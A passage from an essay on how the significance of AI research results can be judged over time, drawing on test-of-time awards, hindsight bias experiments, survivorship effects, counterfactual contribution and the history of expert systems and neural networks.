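The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its 2025 award to Adam, a method of training networks that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The runner-up was the paper that introduced attention, which transformers depend on and which lets a translation system focus on different words of the source sentence as it produces the translation. ICLR (2025) praised both for their lasting influence. The 2026 winners, according to ICLR (2026), were DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous movements such as those of a robot arm, and DCGAN.

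ICML gave its 2025 *Test of Time Award* to the paper on batch normalisation. NeurIPS (2025) chose Faster R-CNN, an object detector with more than 56,700 citations. ICML's 2026 award went to a 2016 paper on asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*).

| Award | Paper | Reception when new |
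|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Adam | Poster, no talk |
| ICLR 2025, runner-up | Attention | Talk |
| ICML 2025 | Batch normalisation | Most new image classifiers used it within a year or so |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Faster R-CNN | Solid results, but a reviewer found the training complicated |
| ICLR 2026 | DCGAN | Poster, no talk |
| ICLR 2026 | DDPG | Poster, no talk |
| ICML 2026 | Asynchronous reinforcement learning | A reviewer called it largely ad hoc |

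Reviewers accepted all of these papers, but ICLR's organisers chose the future winners for talks about as often as chance would predict. ICLR (2015) lists talks for 11 of 31 papers, and ICLR (2016) for about a fifth. At those rates, a random draw would have given talks to about one of the four ICLR papers in the table, and one did get a talk. Four papers are too few to say much about the organisers' judgement. ICLR's 2016 best-paper awards went to two other papers, including *Deep Compression*, which became a standard reference on making networks smaller. ICML's *Awards* (2016) lists three other papers honoured that year, including one on generating pictures pixel by pixel that also had many successors.

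The original reviews are more informative. The gain from Faster R-CNN became obvious in months rather than ten years. A NeurIPS reviewer called its results solid but complained that the researchers had set many parameters by hand. The method was soon the basis of winning entries in two 2015 contests, and by the following year a NeurIPS reviewer of another paper described it as the "best performing" approach.

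*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) is a harder case. Its method beat the best Atari results of the time in half the training time, using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. One ICML reviewer called the work "largely an ad-hoc experimental study" and thought it rested on heuristic assumptions, such as that parallel learners would probably explore different things. Ten years later, the awards announcement praised the insight that parallel learners make training more stable. The two judgements are compatible, because the reviewer was right that the paper contained no theory, and the idea still turned out to be useful.

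The announcement also credits the paper with a major part in the success of reinforcement learning for language models. No reviewer could have known that in 2016. Danto's argument about later events applies to this part of the award, but not to the Atari results.

Test-of-time awards largely confirm uptake that is already visible in citation counts. ICML used citations and reputation to draw up its 2026 shortlist of eight papers, then consulted specialists. *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) compared 40 award-winning papers from computing conferences with the most cited 5% of papers of the same age, and found that 25 of the 40 ranked first by citations.

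A paper can also have great influence and still miss the award, so we learn very little about a paper from its lack of a prize after ten years. The 2015 diffusion paper appeared at the same ICML conference as batch normalisation, but in 2025 it received neither the award nor one of the two honourable mentions. By 2026 both of ICML's outstanding new papers concerned diffusion, and ICLR noted in its tribute to DCGAN that image generation had since moved from GANs to diffusion models. The committee was not necessarily wrong, since it had only three places and batch normalisation was a strong candidate.

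### Hindsight bias and forgotten failures

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, 100 people read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told one group of 20 nothing about how the war ended. He told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the events in the account.

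| Ending | Estimate by people who did not know the result | Estimate by people who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People who believed an ending had happened rated it about 18 percentage points more likely on average, although at most one of the endings could have been true. The bias persisted in further experiments when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, or to guess how others without that knowledge had answered. He and Ruth Beyth also asked people to recall forecasts they had made before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they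 really had.

Hindsight therefore makes past reviewers look more foolish than they were, and past sceptics look wiser. It also affects judgements about the 2012 video system. The effort needed to extend its vocabulary was already plain in 2012, but it is easier to consider that effort decisive now that neural networks have succeeded. Forecasts and reviews written at the time are valuable because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Any probabilities they include can also show how confident people were.

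Survivorship causes a related error. People remember successful ideas and forget the failures that looked just as good, so they learn what successes had in common but not how often those features led to success. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 papers become important and that 6 of the 10 looked ad hoc at first. If 594 of the other 990 also looked ad hoc, the chance that such a paper becomes important is

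6 / (6 + 594) = 1%

which is the same as for papers in general. If only 194 of the others looked ad hoc, the chance is 3%, and looking ad hoc would actually be a mildly good sign. The list of ten successes is identical in both cases. The test-of-time winners therefore cannot tell a reviewer how seriously to take a complaint about ad hoc methods. For that, somebody would have to follow up the papers that received the same complaint and then disappeared.

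In *The Long Game of Research*, Vardi argues for patience by describing a meeting at an industrial laboratory in the early 1990s, where someone dismissed important early work on data mining because it had gone on for two years without clearly leading anywhere. The story is a fair warning against impatience, but people rarely write columns about projects that managers stopped after two years and that would have led nowhere.

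### Whether someone else would have found it

Even a perfect record of what followed a result does not show what would have happened without it. The claim that later advances depended on a paper means that they would have been delayed, or never made, without it.

The history of diffusion models suggests how hard it is to judge, even in hindsight, how much a later advance depended on an earlier paper. Ho's team built directly on the 2015 paper, so it seems to have done much to make their work possible. But Song and Ermon had reached a closely related method in 2019 by another route, training a network to estimate which direction of change makes a noisy picture more probable. In 2020 Song, Sohl-Dickstein and others put both methods into one mathematical framework. The second route might have led to much the same image generators a year or so later, or it might have stalled without the first,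 and there is no way to test which.

AlexNet raises the same question. Other neural networks were winning contests to recognise traffic signs and to screen molecules for use as drugs at around the same time, so another network would probably have made the case before long. A simple estimate of a result's contribution is

contribution ≈ value per year × years until someone else would have found it

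If a method is worth $100 million a year and a rival would have found it six months later, discovering it contributes $50 million. Discovering a method worth $10 million a year that nobody else would have found for ten years contributes $100 million. Citation counts and prizes mostly reflect the value of the method, and hardly reflect how long it would have taken someone else to find it.

*CausalCite* (2023) proposes a partial remedy. It estimates an earlier paper's effect by comparing the citations of a paper that built on it with those of papers on similar subjects that did not. In a test on 72 test-of-time award winners and 720 other papers from the same conferences and years, the three winners given as examples scored ten to a hundred times as high as the other papers. This is better than counting citations, but the comparison papers were written after the earlier result already existed,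 so the method cannot show whether someone else would have produced that result the following year.

### The neats, the scruffs and the expert systems

In the 2012 post that praised the video demonstration, Hanson also assessed the previous two decades of AI research. Researchers had long been divided between "neats", who wanted methods founded on mathematics and theory, and "scruffs", who preferred to build things and see what worked, and worried less about why. Hanson remembered presenting a paper on probability at the main AI conference in 1991, where a questioner asked how it could be AI "since it uses math". By 2012 mathematics was so widely accepted that he declared the neats the easy winners.

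He had good reason for this. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave AI a new basis in the 1980s with Bayesian networks, which update degrees of belief as evidence arrives. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules for analysing sentences. A textbook that emphasised probability became the standard after 1995, and in 2011 Pearl received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

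AlexNet won its contest about two months after Hanson's post, and the verdict now needs qualifying. He was right that mathematics would last, since networks learn using calculus and probability. But if the neats' victory meant that theory would guide what people built, it did not last. Batch normalisation spread although its inventors' explanation for it was probably wrong, and the asynchronous methods that ICML honoured in 2026 came with no theoretical analysis. Pearl himself dismissed the newer methods as "just fitting a curve to data". The scruffs were right about trial and error but not much else, because many of their programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, which learning from data replaced.

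More hindsight does not necessarily lead to a better judgement. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. By the late 1970s, most computer scientists considered neural networks discredited. Someone looking back in 1980, with about twenty years of hindsight, would probably have judged Rosenblatt's work a dead end. Excitement about neural networks returned in the mid-1990s, but they were then marginal until the 2010s. Three researchers who had persisted with them received the 2018 Turing Award.

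Early success can mislead just as badly, as it did with the expert systems of the 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that investment in these rule-based programs is typically estimated at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and start-ups sold tools for building them. Anyone who measured significance by uptake would have rated expert systems very highly. Then sales collapsed, and none of the four best-known specialist companies still exists. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

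Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. Even correct answers were sometimes of little use. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for example, did not save doctors much time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Researchers knew during the boom about one of the main problems, which was that most of the cost of an expert system lay in getting knowledge out of specialists and writing it down. "Knowledge acquisition" became a topic in its own right at the main American AI conference in 1986, with four papers. The trouble was already visible in the cost of each new set of rules, though not in the conference's attendance figures that year.

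Then people overcorrected and came to see expert systems as a failed technology. The technique stayed in use, but people stopped calling it AI. Oracle and other database systems added rule processing, and companies continued to automate decisions with encoded rules under the name "business logic".

### How long to wait

The time needed for a fair verdict depends on which kind of significance is in question.

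| Meaning | Usual wait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Weeks or months, once someone runs a fair comparison | Three months for the retest of reasoning models |
| Reach | Months if suitable data and models exist, otherwise years | Five years for preference learning, from robots and games to capable language models |
| Explanatory value | Often years | Three years before researchers tested the explanation of batch normalisation |
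| Uptake | First signs within months, most of it within five years, occasionally decades | Months for Faster R-CNN, about five years for diffusion |
| Enabling role | Five to ten years for a reasonable estimate | Attention, from translation to language models |

Some of these waits are avoidable. For instance, researchers could have compared neural recommendation methods with simple ones years earlier. We can never fully know whether later advances would have happened without an earlier one, because we can't observe that alternative history. Verdicts on whole approaches can also change again, as they did for neural networks.

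Faster research shortens the part of the delay that is spent on research. If AI agents can rerun an experiment overnight, people should learn within days whether a gain is real. Other delays may not shrink at the same rate. Suppose a method needs three years of follow-up experiments, and then two more years for enough people to notice them, before it is recognised. Doubling the speed of research would cut the wait from five years to three and a half. The reduction might be smaller, because faster research also produces more papers that compete for the same readers.

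Faster progress also reduces the time until someone else would have found the same result. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation was important, but if either company had not tried, it would probably have come only slightly later.
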